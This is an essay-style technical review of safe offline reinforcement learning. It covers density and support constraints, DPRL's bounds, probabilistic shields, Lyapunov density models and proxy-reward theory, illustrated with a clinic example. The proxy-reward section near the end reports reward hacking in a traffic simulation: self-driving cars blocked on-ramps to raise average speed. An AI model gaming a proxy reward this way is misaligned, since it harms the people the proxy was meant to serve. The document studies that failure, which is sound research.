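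Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the improvement achievable with any α, even one chosen with perfect knowledge. When C_diff is large, keeping the allowed loss below a given ζ requires a large α. The improvement over the old policy is at most h(α)/(1−γ)², where h decreases as α grows, so a strict safety requirement can leave little room for improvement. The published statement is informal and doesn't specify h, so it doesn't give a limit for a particular dataset.

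### From staying close to staying within the support

Singh and colleagues propose to restrict the new policy to the support of the old one, meaning the actions the old policy sometimes takes. Within the support, it should be free to choose. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with what they call density constraints, which keep the two policies' action probabilities close. (These constraints do not involve the visitation density μ(s,a).)

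Mao and colleagues prove that closeness limits improvement. If the total variation distance between the two policies is at most √ε in each state, the new return exceeds the old one by at most

2R_max √ε / (1−γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 allows an improvement of at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, even if the data contain a much better action. At a distance of 0.05, the limit is 10 and rules out nothing. The result therefore counts only against very tight constraints.

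Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, changes which values CQL lowers. Standard CQL raises the values of all recorded actions, including common bad ones. ReDS trains an extra model to find actions that are common in the data but have poor estimated values, and lowers those too. For a table of values, the update becomes

Q(s,a) = target − α × ( ½ [π(a|s)/μ(a|s) + g(a|s)] − 1 ),

where g is large for actions that the new policy rarely takes. The ratio of action probabilities remains, with half its former weight, so a good but rare action still has a penalty. The result is only an approximate support constraint.

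ReDS reached the goal of the maze in 80% of attempts. Singh and colleagues also built four datasets for a simulated four-legged robot in larger mazes. On the two where the amount of randomness varied between regions, ReDS scored 73 and 53, while CQL scored 55 and 42. On the two where the routes were systematically biased, ReDS scored 74 and 45, while CQL scored 73 and 50. In a difficult sorting task with a robot arm, success rose from 6.1% to 23.1%, but it hardly changed in an easier version with more uniform data. The maze scores are averages over three seeds, taken from the stage of training that performed best when the policies were run.

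Two older methods that also aim for a support constraint scored 0 on all four maze datasets, which suggests that such a constraint is hard to get working in practice.

A support constraint also allows actions with hardly any evidence behind them. The clinic gave drug A to one of ten crisis patients, so the drug lies within the support, but its estimated value depends on one person. In the ten-action example, a learner that could choose any action within the support would take one of the lucky bad actions and earn −1.05 on average. Sharma and colleagues also object that a few noisy actions or rewards can make support-constrained policies unsafe.

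A more accurate model of the support doesn't remove the problem, because the lucky actions are inside the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to locate the support's boundary but places no restriction on choices inside it, so the policy can still choose those actions.

Mao and colleagues avoid modelling the old policy. Their learner may choose any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and the distance is

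ε exp(−α A(s,a)),

where A(s,a) is the recorded action's estimated advantage over the state's average value. It searches widely around poor actions and stays close to good ones. This brings value into the constraint, but through estimates that can themselves be wrong. Mao and colleagues consider those estimates fairly reliable because they concern recorded actions. The lucky crisis patient's treatment is a recorded action too.

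They also prove that the neighbourhoods approximate the true support if a given state has enough recorded actions. The number needed is proportional to (2/ε)^d, where ε is the neighbourhood radius and d is the number of action dimensions. With three dimensions, halving the radius requires eight times as many actions. In continuous spaces, most states have only one recorded action, so this condition usually isn't met.

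### Is the density filter's guarantee "arbitrarily loose"?

Sharma and colleagues also criticize the theory behind the density filter. They write that the guarantee of Liu and colleagues is "arbitrarily loose" when the selected pairs have enough observations but a low value under the behaviour policy.

Liu and colleagues' theorem does not show that a high-density action is good, because no term in its bound contains the value of a particular state-action pair. If the average return of a frequent action fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the bound would be the same. A frequent bad action is an easy case, because there is enough data for the learner to identify it as bad and avoid it.

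The factor 1/b loosens the bound if the count threshold stays fixed while the dataset grows. If the clinic collects four times as many rows and all the new ones concern rare situations, the sampling-error term doubles even though the evidence on the trusted pairs is unchanged. Sharma and colleagues are right to count this as a weakness, and their own bound does not have it.

The bound also depends on the comparison policy. In the forest, suppose each trajectory ends after one forest state. At γ = 0.9, the policy that always takes the good action has an escape probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which adds 0.9V_max to the bound. The learner can therefore miss the good action without violating the theorem. Given enough data, the theorem does guarantee a policy about as good as the middle road, because the middle road stays on frequent state-action pairs.

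So a tight bound can still guarantee only 0.5 when 0.9 was available. Sharma and colleagues may have had this shortfall in mind, but it comes from which policies the data cover well. The shortfall would have the same cause if the middle road were excellent and the forest slightly better, but it would be small.

### Changing a decision only with evidence that it helps

Sharma and colleagues' own method, Decision Points RL (DPRL), tests an action's count and its value separately. It may recommend action a in state s only if

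N(s,a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂_b(s,a) ≥ V̂_b(s).

Here Q̂_b(s,a) is the average return recorded after action a in state s, and V̂_b(s) is the average return recorded from s across all recorded actions. In both cases, the old policy makes all later decisions. A state with at least one such action is a decision point. In every other state, DPRL returns "DEFER" and leaves the decision to whoever made it before.

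In the ten-action example with N∧ = 50, the average return from the state is about 0.45. The bad actions fail the count test, but the mediocre and good actions pass both tests, and DPRL chooses the good one. In the forest, the good action has 500 visits and an average of 0.9, so it passes too. The forest states have too few visits, so DPRL defers there.

SPIBB copies the old policy's probabilities for untrusted actions, whereas DPRL defers decisions to the doctor and so needs no model of those probabilities during training. This suits a clinic where the program advises doctors. If it replaced them, it would need an estimate of their behaviour, with the errors that Simão and colleagues measured for SPIBB. Sharma and colleagues point out that evaluating the combined policy before it is used also requires either a silent trial in which the doctors take part or an estimate of what they would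 do.

The value test can exclude an action that helps only when a later decision also changes. Suppose a drug helps only if the doctor lowers another drug's dose the following month, which the clinic's doctors rarely do. The drug's recorded returns are then poor, so DPRL excludes it, although making both changes would be an improvement.

### Planning from one decision point to the next

After DPRL recommends an action, it may defer several decisions before the next decision point. It therefore plans in a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps can vary in duration.

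Suppose an unstable patient receives a recommended drug in January, has a crisis in February and is stable in March. The unstable and stable states are decision points but the crisis state is not, so the planner records a two-month jump from unstable to stable. The discounted rewards along the way add up to 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the discount for the jump is 0.9² = 0.81. If the stable state has a value of 8, this course has a value of 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48.

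From all such jumps, DPRL estimates the probability of each next decision point s′, the average reward R̃(s,a) on the way and the average discount γ̃(s,a,s′). It then repeatedly chooses the permitted action with the highest

R̃(s,a) + E[ γ̃(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

and recalculates V until the values settle. In the forest, both branches end in the same final state, so a single jump can carry the recorded reward across the rare states. The planner never needs a separate value for any of them.

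Laroche and colleagues used similar long steps in their proof for SPIBB, whereas DPRL uses them in the algorithm. DPRL's guarantee covers any choice among the permitted actions, so an error in this planning can reduce the improvement but does not invalidate the bound.

### The bound for discrete states

Let C(N∧) be the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ visits. Theorem 1 of Sharma and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

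ρ(π_DP) − ρ(π_b) ≥ −V_max/(1−γ) × √( (1/N∧) log( C(N∧)/δ ) ).

The proof starts from the performance-difference identity, in which the difference in return equals 1/(1−γ) times the average true advantage, Q_b(s,a) − V_b(s), over the new policy's visits. Deferred states contribute nothing because both policies act alike there. At decision points, the estimated advantage is at least 0, so the true advantage can fall below 0 by at most the estimation error.

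Bounding that error takes some care, because trajectories in which the patient received the action count towards both averages. Sharma and colleagues split each of these returns at the moment of the action and treat the pieces as independent. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, then gives

Pr(true advantage < −ε) ≤ exp( −ε² N∧ / V_max² )

for one pair. Giving each of the C(N∧) pairs an equal share of δ produces the theorem. (The last line of the proof has 1/(2N∧) in place of 1/N∧, but the preceding steps lead to 1/N∧.)

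With 200 trusted pairs, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and N∧ = 100,000, the bound is

10 × √( log(4,000) / 100,000 ) × V_max ≈ 0.09 V_max.

If the 200 pairs come from 100 states with two actions each, SPIBB's bound at the same threshold is about 1.6V_max before subtracting the estimated improvement, so it guarantees little. DPRL's bound is smaller mainly because it needs only averages of recorded returns, which avoids the factor 2^|S|. Scholl and colleagues' repair of Soft-SPIBB avoids the factor in the same way.

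The data requirement is still large, since 200 pairs with 100,000 visits each require at least 20 million rows. The proof also uses only one return per trajectory for each pair, so N∧ has to count trajectories. In the clinic, the 700 rows for stable patients on drug B might come from only 100 patients who visited every month, in which case the count would be 100.

The theorem limits the loss but does not guarantee a gain, because its right-hand side is never positive, although Sharma and colleagues describe the result as safe improvement. A stricter value test would guarantee a gain. In the example, each estimated advantage is off by at most about 0.009V_max. If DPRL changed a decision only when the estimated advantage exceeded this margin, the same argument would prove that the change helps.

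### A count that depends on the data

The list of C(N∧) pairs depends on the same dataset as the returns, but the proof divides δ among the pairs as if the list had been fixed beforehand. Counts and returns are related, because the number of patients who reach a later state depends on how their earlier treatments turned out, and those results also enter the earlier returns. Selecting pairs by their counts can therefore favour pairs with unusual returns.

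The appendix does not cover this. Sharma and colleagues have not revised the preprint since October 2024, and the abstract of their 2025 published version still describes guarantees that depend only on the counts of frequently observed pairs.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general problem of testing something with the same data that helped to choose it. One standard solution is to correct for everything that might have been chosen. For DPRL, this means replacing C(N∧) with |S||A|, the number of possible state-action pairs. With a million possible pairs, the bound in the example rises from 0.09V_max to 0.13V_max. The increase is modest because the number is inside a logarithm, but the bound then depends on the size of the state and action spaces, which Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid.

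Another solution is to choose the pairs on one half of the trajectories and estimate their values on the other. If each half has 50,000 visits to every trusted pair, the bound is again about 0.13V_max. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the data this way for a related method that also falls back on a baseline where it is uncertain. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its learner returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended.

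Cho and colleagues use all the data for both purposes. They add noise to the selection, so that no single record can influence it much, and then widen the confidence bounds slightly. When a company had to choose who should receive text messages, this method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives. Their theory covers one decision per person, so applying it to DPRL would require a new proof for sequences of decisions.

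The gap thus affects the exact form of Theorem 1 more than the idea behind it. A valid bound of nearly the same size exists when the number of possible pairs is finite.

### Continuous states

When almost no state occurs twice, DPRL compares a new patient's state with its neighbours, the recorded states within a distance r. For each action, it counts the neighbours in which that action was taken and averages their returns. An action qualifies if it was taken in at least N∧ neighbours and its average return is no lower than that of the whole neighbourhood. DPRL recommends the qualifying action with the highest average, or defers if there is none. This version does not plan over several decisions, and it has to store the entire dataset.

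A larger r provides more neighbours but makes them less similar to the patient. Let ε_r be the largest difference in Q-value between two points within distance r of each other, and let M(r,N∧) be the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-populated region. Theorem 2 of Sharma and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_DP) − ρ(π_b) ≥ −V_max/(1−γ) × √( (1/(2N∧)) log( M(r,N∧)/δ ) ) − 3ε_r.

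The proof applies the earlier argument to the centres of the balls. It adds one ε_r for using neighbours' returns, another for moving to a nearby centre and a third for moving back.

But these errors affect the advantage of a single decision, and the performance-difference identity sums advantages over all future decisions. By the proof's steps, the last term should therefore be 3ε_r/(1−γ). If values differ by up to 0.01V_max within a neighbourhood, the correct term at γ = 0.9 is 0.3V_max instead of 0.03V_max.

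The data also determine M(r,N∧), so the continuous theorem has the same gap as the discrete one. Here, the correction would have to use the number of balls needed to cover the entire space. Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating M(r,N∧) with a clustering algorithm. Estimating ε_r is harder because it depends on unknown true values. Two patients can be close in every recorded measurement and still differ in something the clinic did not record.

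### Tests in simulation

The discrete version's main test is a 10 × 10 grid with a "careless" expert. The expert acts optimally except in a few states, where it takes the worst action with probability 0.9. Sharma and colleagues drew 500 random datasets and varied their size from 10 to 500 trajectories. DPRL had a better CVaR than SPIBB, CQL and the density filter, and a similar average return. SPIBB's CVaR fell when it had to estimate the expert's policy.

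Raising N∧ made DPRL safer but lowered its average return, because it permitted the optimal action in fewer states. Even if the expert took the optimal action every time it avoided the worst one, a state would need about 200 visits before the optimal action reached the chosen threshold of 20.

This test suits DPRL well because the mistakes are large and occur in a few known types of state, and the data include some examples of the better action. DPRL can also leave all other decisions to the real expert, while the version of SPIBB that estimates the expert's policy must act on that estimate. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of both the decision rule and access to a competent expert.

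For continuous states, Sharma and colleagues used five Atari games with 100,000 samples each. The expert erred half the time. According to the main text, it erred by taking the worst action, but according to the appendix, it took actions from a network that had completed a tenth of its training, which is a much milder kind of error. A learned representation reduced each state to 16 numbers, which DPRL used to find neighbours.

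DPRL learned good policies in all five games. In every game, the best count threshold was 5, the lowest value tried. But the competing methods were adaptations. SPIBB and the density filter used decision trees instead of neural networks, and CQL used a small network with 16 hidden units. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how DPRL compares with well-tuned standard versions of these methods.

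Neither the grid nor the Atari experiments test the theorems at settings where the bounds are useful. The highest threshold tried in either is N∧ = 30, and even there, with only one trusted pair, the discrete bound at δ = 0.05 exceeds V_max for every γ above about 0.68. As with SPIBB, the evidence for safety at practical thresholds comes from the simulations.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

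Sharma and colleagues also applied DPRL to hospital records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The actions were 16 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They used 500 patient trajectories with 28,944 transitions for training and another 1,000 trajectories for the final evaluation.

The method measured similarity with 29 features, including blood pressure, urine output and recent doses, and gave some more weight than others. These choices determine who counts as a neighbour. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, an earlier study with a related method, used 123 variables and revised its decision points several times after feedback from clinicians.

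With N∧ = 50, DPRL deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. A trajectory has about 58 decisions on average, so DPRL would recommend a treatment fewer than three times per patient. Sharma and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since doctors can review a short list of proposed changes. DPRL was also the only method with a higher estimated return than the doctors' policy.

That estimate comes from the records because nobody treated patients according to the new policy. Sharma and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the Q-values with a correction based on the doctors' estimated action probabilities. They expect both parts to be imperfect where there is little data. Frequent deferral helps because the new policy then matches the doctors' in most decisions, so the estimate needs less correction.

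A high density does not correct for unrecorded differences between patients. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked likely to recover, its average return would be high even if the drug had no effect. Having many such patients would make the average more precise, but not a better measure of the drug's effect.

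## Does staying where data are dense keep a system safe?

People call a policy safe if its return is about as high as that of the policy it replaces, if it avoids harmful states, or if it stays near the recorded data. A policy can have any one of these properties without the others. The guarantees discussed so far concern return, and data density only helps to prove them.

### Return, harm and familiarity

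Suppose that an early death at the clinic cuts a patient's return to 2.

| Policy | Early deaths | Average return of other patients | Average return overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 1% | 7.0 | 6.95 |
| New policy | 6% | 7.3 | 6.98 |

The new policy counts as an improvement even though six times as many patients die early under it. With a tolerance of ζ = 0.5, early deaths could rise to 16% before the policy failed the test.

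If an early death counted as 0 instead of 2, the averages would be 6.93 for the doctors and 6.86 for the new policy, so the new policy would look worse. But under any finite penalty, enough small gains can outweigh a death. A very large penalty also means the proofs require more data. SPIBB's count threshold grows with V_max², so a penalty that makes the range of returns ten times as wide requires 100 times as many visits for the same ζ.

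Copying the old policy doesn't reduce harm either. With a threshold of 100 rows, SPIBB treats crisis patients as the doctors did, so the patients' death rate stays the same. We can call the result safe only if the doctors' policy was acceptable.

Density also doesn't measure harm. In a hospice's data, states close to death have high density, while a harmless new treatment has a density of 0 until someone tries it. A guarantee about harm needs information about which states are harmful, and visit counts don't contain it.

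### A shield computed from counts

A shield is a rule that bars actions whose risk of an unsafe outcome is too high. Computing one normally requires a model of the environment. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen compute one from a fixed dataset. The user must also supply the unsafe states, a set of target states, and a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

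The method first builds an interval around each estimated transition probability. The interval extends to either side by

η = √( log(2/δ_T) / (2N(s,a)) ),

where δ_T is the overall error probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. All the intervals together should then contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next, the method computes the worst-case chance W of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. W is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Elsewhere,

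W(s,a) = min over P of Σ P(s′) × [max over a′ of W(s′,a′)],

where P ranges over all distributions that the intervals allow. The shield permits an action only if W(s,a) > 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

In the clinic, death is the unsafe state and stability is the target, with θ = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and 15 possible transitions. Six of the nine crisis patients on drug B recovered. For nine visits, η is 0.56, so the worst-case chance of recovery is 0.67 − 0.56, or about 0.10. For drug A, which only one patient received, the worst-case chance is practically 0.

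Now suppose that, of the 2,392 unstable patients on drug A, 60% became stable, 30% stayed unstable and 10% entered a crisis. Here η is only 0.034. In the worst case, 56.6% become stable and 13.4% enter a crisis. If drug A is also the best choice for those who stay unstable, then

W = 0.566 + 0.3W + 0.134 × 0.10,

which gives about 0.83. Drug A therefore passes for unstable patients.

Neither drug passes in a crisis. The safety theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. If none does, the method keeps the action closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it. With a margin of 0.05, every crisis patient would get drug B, but the theorem would not limit their risk.

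Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB by removing the barred actions from the old policy and dividing their probability equally among the permitted ones. If the old probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield bars the first action, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. SPIBB then copies this shielded policy wherever data are scarce. SPIBB's improvement guarantee is also relative to the shielded policy, which may have a lower expected return than the original.

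Under the theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every permitted action leaves a true chance of at least 1 − θ of reaching a target safely, provided the system then takes the safest available actions. The learned policy may instead choose other permitted actions, and their risks add up.

Suppose a treatment always stabilizes an unstable patient, while waiting carries a 10% risk of death each month and otherwise changes nothing. The shield allows waiting at θ = 0.2 because 90% of patients survive the month and can then have the treatment. The same reasoning applies every month, so a policy that always waits satisfies the shield at every step, yet 65% of its patients die within ten months. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

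The intervals also have a small flaw. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the recorded frequencies, but the method centres its intervals on estimates that include imaginary observations from a prior. If all ten visits to a pair had the same one of two possible outcomes, a prior weight of 5 per outcome would lower that outcome's estimate from 1 to 0.75. The difference shrinks as the counts grow, but at low counts the stated confidence isn't strictly guaranteed.

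### What the shielding tests measured

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four problems, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs per experiment:

| Problem | States | Actions | Count threshold N∧ | Accepted risk θ | Avoid | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | Five traps | Goal |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | Waterfall | Edge of the waterfall |
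| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | Holes in the ice | Goal |
| Pacman | About 118,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | Two ghosts | Goal |

The shielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI generally did better than the originals with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The two versions performed about equally well with large datasets. The difference was greatest on Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Part of the advantage may come from the list of possible transitions, which the unshielded methods don't use.

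These results are weaker evidence about accidents, because Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly by whether the average return was negative. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative average proves that accidents happen, but a policy can also have accidents and still average a positive return. For example, if reaching the goal is worth 1 and falling into a hole is worth −1, a policy that falls into a hole 40% of the time and otherwise reaches the goal averages 0.2 before discounting.

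Wet Chicken's safety requirement is also a problem, because the boat satisfies it as soon as it reaches the edge of the waterfall, the most dangerous place on the river. Going over the edge afterwards doesn't violate the requirement.

The amount of data matters here too. On Frozen Lake, an action that could end in a hole needs at least about 120 visits to pass, even if it never ended in one in the data. On Pacman, where θ is 0.01, an action that could lead directly into a ghost needs at least 80,000 visits. Unless the datasets were enormous, the method must often have kept the best available action in such states without a guarantee.

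The best θ also depends on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset narrows the intervals, so more actions pass, and on some problems the shielded old policy got worse. Galesloot and colleagues chose values of θ that worked well for small datasets. They also note that a shield can block actions with high rewards and only a small risk.

### Common now, rare later

A density threshold on the current state and action doesn't ensure that later ones will also be common in the data. For example, an unstable patient given a common treatment can still go into crisis, and there are hardly any data on crises.

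Planning several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, prove this with a learner on a number line. It starts at 0, earns more by moving right, and plans ten moves ahead. The dataset contains:

| Position | Recorded action | Density of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −9 | Move left | 1/22 |
| −10 | Stay | 1/22 |
| 0 to 9 | Move right | 1/22 |
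| 10 | 100 different actions | 1/2,200 |

If the learner requires a density of at least 1/22, ten moves to the right meet that threshold. After the first move, the data contain no way back, and the learner ends up at 10, where every action is rare. A longer planning horizon would avoid this trap, but a longer trap exists for any horizon. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that the learner knows the true densities and the results of all actions.

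The density filter of Liu and colleagues accounts better for later steps, because giving rare state-action pairs a value of 0 also lowers the values of pairs that lead to them. But the policy can still enter the trap if it collects enough reward along the way.

Kang and colleagues combine the density with the dynamics of the system. Their Lyapunov density model assigns each pair the value

G(s,a) = min over later actions of [max over t of −log μ(s_t,a_t)],

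where t runs over the present and all future steps. It measures the rarest pair the system will have to pass through, even if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. At position 0, G is 7.7 for moving right and 3.1 for moving left, although both moves have the same density.

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can be kept stable. A Lyapunov function is like an energy level that a controller can always keep from rising.

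G can be learned much like Q-values. The learner starts with −log μ(s,a) and repeats the update

G(s,a) ← max( −log μ(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′) ).

Theorem 5.3 of Kang and colleagues concerns the state-action pairs with G(s,a) ≤ −log c. Each has a density of at least c and leads to a state where at least one action again satisfies this condition. A controller that takes only such actions therefore never visits a pair with a density below c.

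The theorem assumes that each action has only one possible result and that G is exactly right. The clinic doesn't meet the first condition, since the same drug can lead to recovery or death.

For a learned G, Kang and colleagues prove a weaker bound that includes the errors in G and in the density model. The simplest form of this bound requires a limit on the density model's error at every point. If training uses a discount factor γ, the bound also weakens with time. Even without errors, the guaranteed density falls from c to c^(1/γᵗ) after t steps, which is about 0.000003 after 100 steps if c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Kang and colleagues also give a version without this decay for systems that settle after a limited number of steps.

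The method was tested on a simulated hopping robot (Hopper), a simulated lunar lander and a simulator of patients with diabetes, with five random seeds each. When each method used its best threshold, this one did better than a density constraint or a constraint based on disagreement between several models. On Hopper, the robot fell when the threshold was too low and stood still when it was too high.

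Kang and colleagues aim to keep learned controllers reliable, which they distinguish from meeting physical safety constraints. Their tests treated failures such as falls as signs that the system had left the region covered by the data, because most states in the data were free of failures. If the dataset contained thousands of steps of a robot lying on the ground, staying on the ground would satisfy the density constraint.

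### Steering towards dense outcomes

Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, equate familiarity with safety more directly. Their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), rewards the policy for actions that lead to common states. The policy maximizes

Q(s,a) + α × E[log μ(s′)],

where μ(s′) is the density of the next state in the data. A cap removes the incentive to seek a higher density than some threshold. The density term uses recorded states with added noise, so that the policy learns to return to familiar states after a disturbance.

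DASP uses a variational model to predict both the next state and its density. The density term covers only one step, so DASP lacks the long-term guarantee of a Lyapunov density model. On the number line, moving right from 0 leads to a state as common as the one on the left.

In their 2026 abstract, Jiang and colleagues still refer to "in-distribution (safe) regions", but their tests mainly measure return. On 15 datasets of robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine, DASP scored 89.0 on average, compared with 86.2 for the next best method. On six AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, it scored 68.6, compared with 68.5. The scores are averages over four seeds.

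Episodes for two of the three MuJoCo robots, Hopper and Walker, end when the robot falls, so a high score implies that the robot seldom falls. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate whether an accident occurred. AntMaze rewards reaching the goal and has no separate measure of harm.

Jiang and colleagues also pushed the robots into unfamiliar states. Under the strongest pushes, DASP's scores fell by 14% to 21%, while those of OSR-10, an earlier correction method, fell by 10% to 24%. DASP scored higher than OSR-10 on Half-cheetah and Walker but lower on Hopper. These results are evidence that both methods can recover from disturbances in these simulations.

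Another test compared "safe" actions, taken from a well-trained policy, with "unsafe" actions chosen at random. DASP gave the policy's actions higher scores, for example 0.64 compared with 0.38 on Half-cheetah, so it can tell them from random ones. But nobody checked whether the random actions caused harm. In a clinic, choosing at random between two harmless drugs would be safe, while a common prescribing error would be unsafe even though it appears often in the data.

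### When the recorded rewards are wrong

A policy can also cause harm because the rewards don't express what the user wants. Pessimism about unfamiliar states sometimes makes up for this. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On Hopper, policies trained on these false rewards often beat the policy that had collected the data, and a few beat policies trained on the true rewards.

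Recording stops when Hopper falls, so longer recordings come from better behaviour. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to whatever lies beyond the data, so it tends to choose actions that keep it within the data for a long time, which on Hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

They prove that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from false rewards under three conditions:

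- The data include every state and action that the best policy visits.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough that leaving the data costs more than the false rewards can make up for.
- The data have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that does nearly as well as possible on the false rewards while staying within the data also has a nearly optimal true return.

Their theory covers several algorithms, including those of Liu and colleagues. However, the density filter assigns rare state-action pairs a value of 0, which is not pessimistic enough if all recorded rewards are also 0, because leaving the data then does not lower the estimated value.

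The third condition is the most demanding. It holds if an optimal policy collected the data, because staying within the data then means copying that policy. It can also hold for data from poor policies if failures end recordings early. For Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of such recordings before training on false rewards.

The experiments covered 15 robot datasets and 15 manipulation tasks, with about 16,000 trained policies. The effect mostly disappeared when the data lacked this bias. On most Half-cheetah datasets, where all recordings are equally long, false rewards produced policies that at best roughly matched the old policy. False rewards also did worse than true ones on Hopper and Walker datasets collected by many policies. When the data are diverse, a policy can stay within the record in more ways, including bad ones, so the learner needs correct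 rewards to choose among them.

One corollary is that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner visits only safe states with high probability. Li and colleagues tested this on Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks that record a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They removed every transition with a cost and trained two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized methods, and costs were generally low except on the "circle" tasks. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

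Such filtering can mislead when outcomes depend on chance. If the clinic deleted the three rows in which a crisis patient on drug B died, the drug would appear to always work in the other six. To avoid this bias, the clinic would have to delete all nine rows. Drug A may also be deadly in a crisis, so no safe policy might be left within the data.

The survival instinct can also preserve behavior that the user wants to change. Li and colleagues warn that a learner may retain social biases from its training data, and that these are hard to correct with new reward labels.

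### Limiting the damage from a proxy reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a related problem in which the learner trains by interacting with its environment instead of from a fixed dataset. The learner's reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and it may be reasonable for ordinary behaviour but misleading elsewhere. In a traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars learned to raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

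Laidlaw and colleagues compare the new policy with a reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's visits, with r above 0. Measure each policy's average reward over its discounted visits, and express the gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 then states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

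where

χ² = Σ d_π(s,a) × ( d_π(s,a)/d_ref(s,a) − 1 ).

Here d_π and d_ref are the distributions of state-action pairs visited by the new policy and the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of the density ratio d_π/d_ref over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is finite only if the new policy avoids pairs that the reference policy never visits.

The proof starts from the fact that, in standardized form, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. The new policy may raise the proxy through the remainder alone. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visits can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², which gives the theorem.

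Suppose the clinic's proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. A policy that doubles the share of visits in which stable patients receive drug B from 7% to 14%, and reduces all other shares in proportion, has a χ² of about 0.075. Any proxy gain above 0.16 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain. For the careless policy, in which crisis patients receive drug A in 10% of visits, χ² is about 100, and the proxy gain must exceed 6 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

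Limiting changes in action probabilities is not enough to keep a system safe. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of that kind can give a general lower bound on the true gain. They illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient and a proxy that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

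They compared chi-squared penalties on action probabilities and on visits. The table gives the median true return over five seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
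| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits did best on all four tasks. But choosing the best weight requires the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy cannot measure. The theorem suggests a weight, but that weight depends on r, and estimating r requires at least some true rewards for the reference policy's visits.

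Like safe policy improvement, the bound concerns only average reward, so it doesn't rule out more accidents.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio by training a network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. This requires running the new policy during training, which the clinic cannot do with its records alone. It would have to estimate the new policy's visits from those records, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that estimate.
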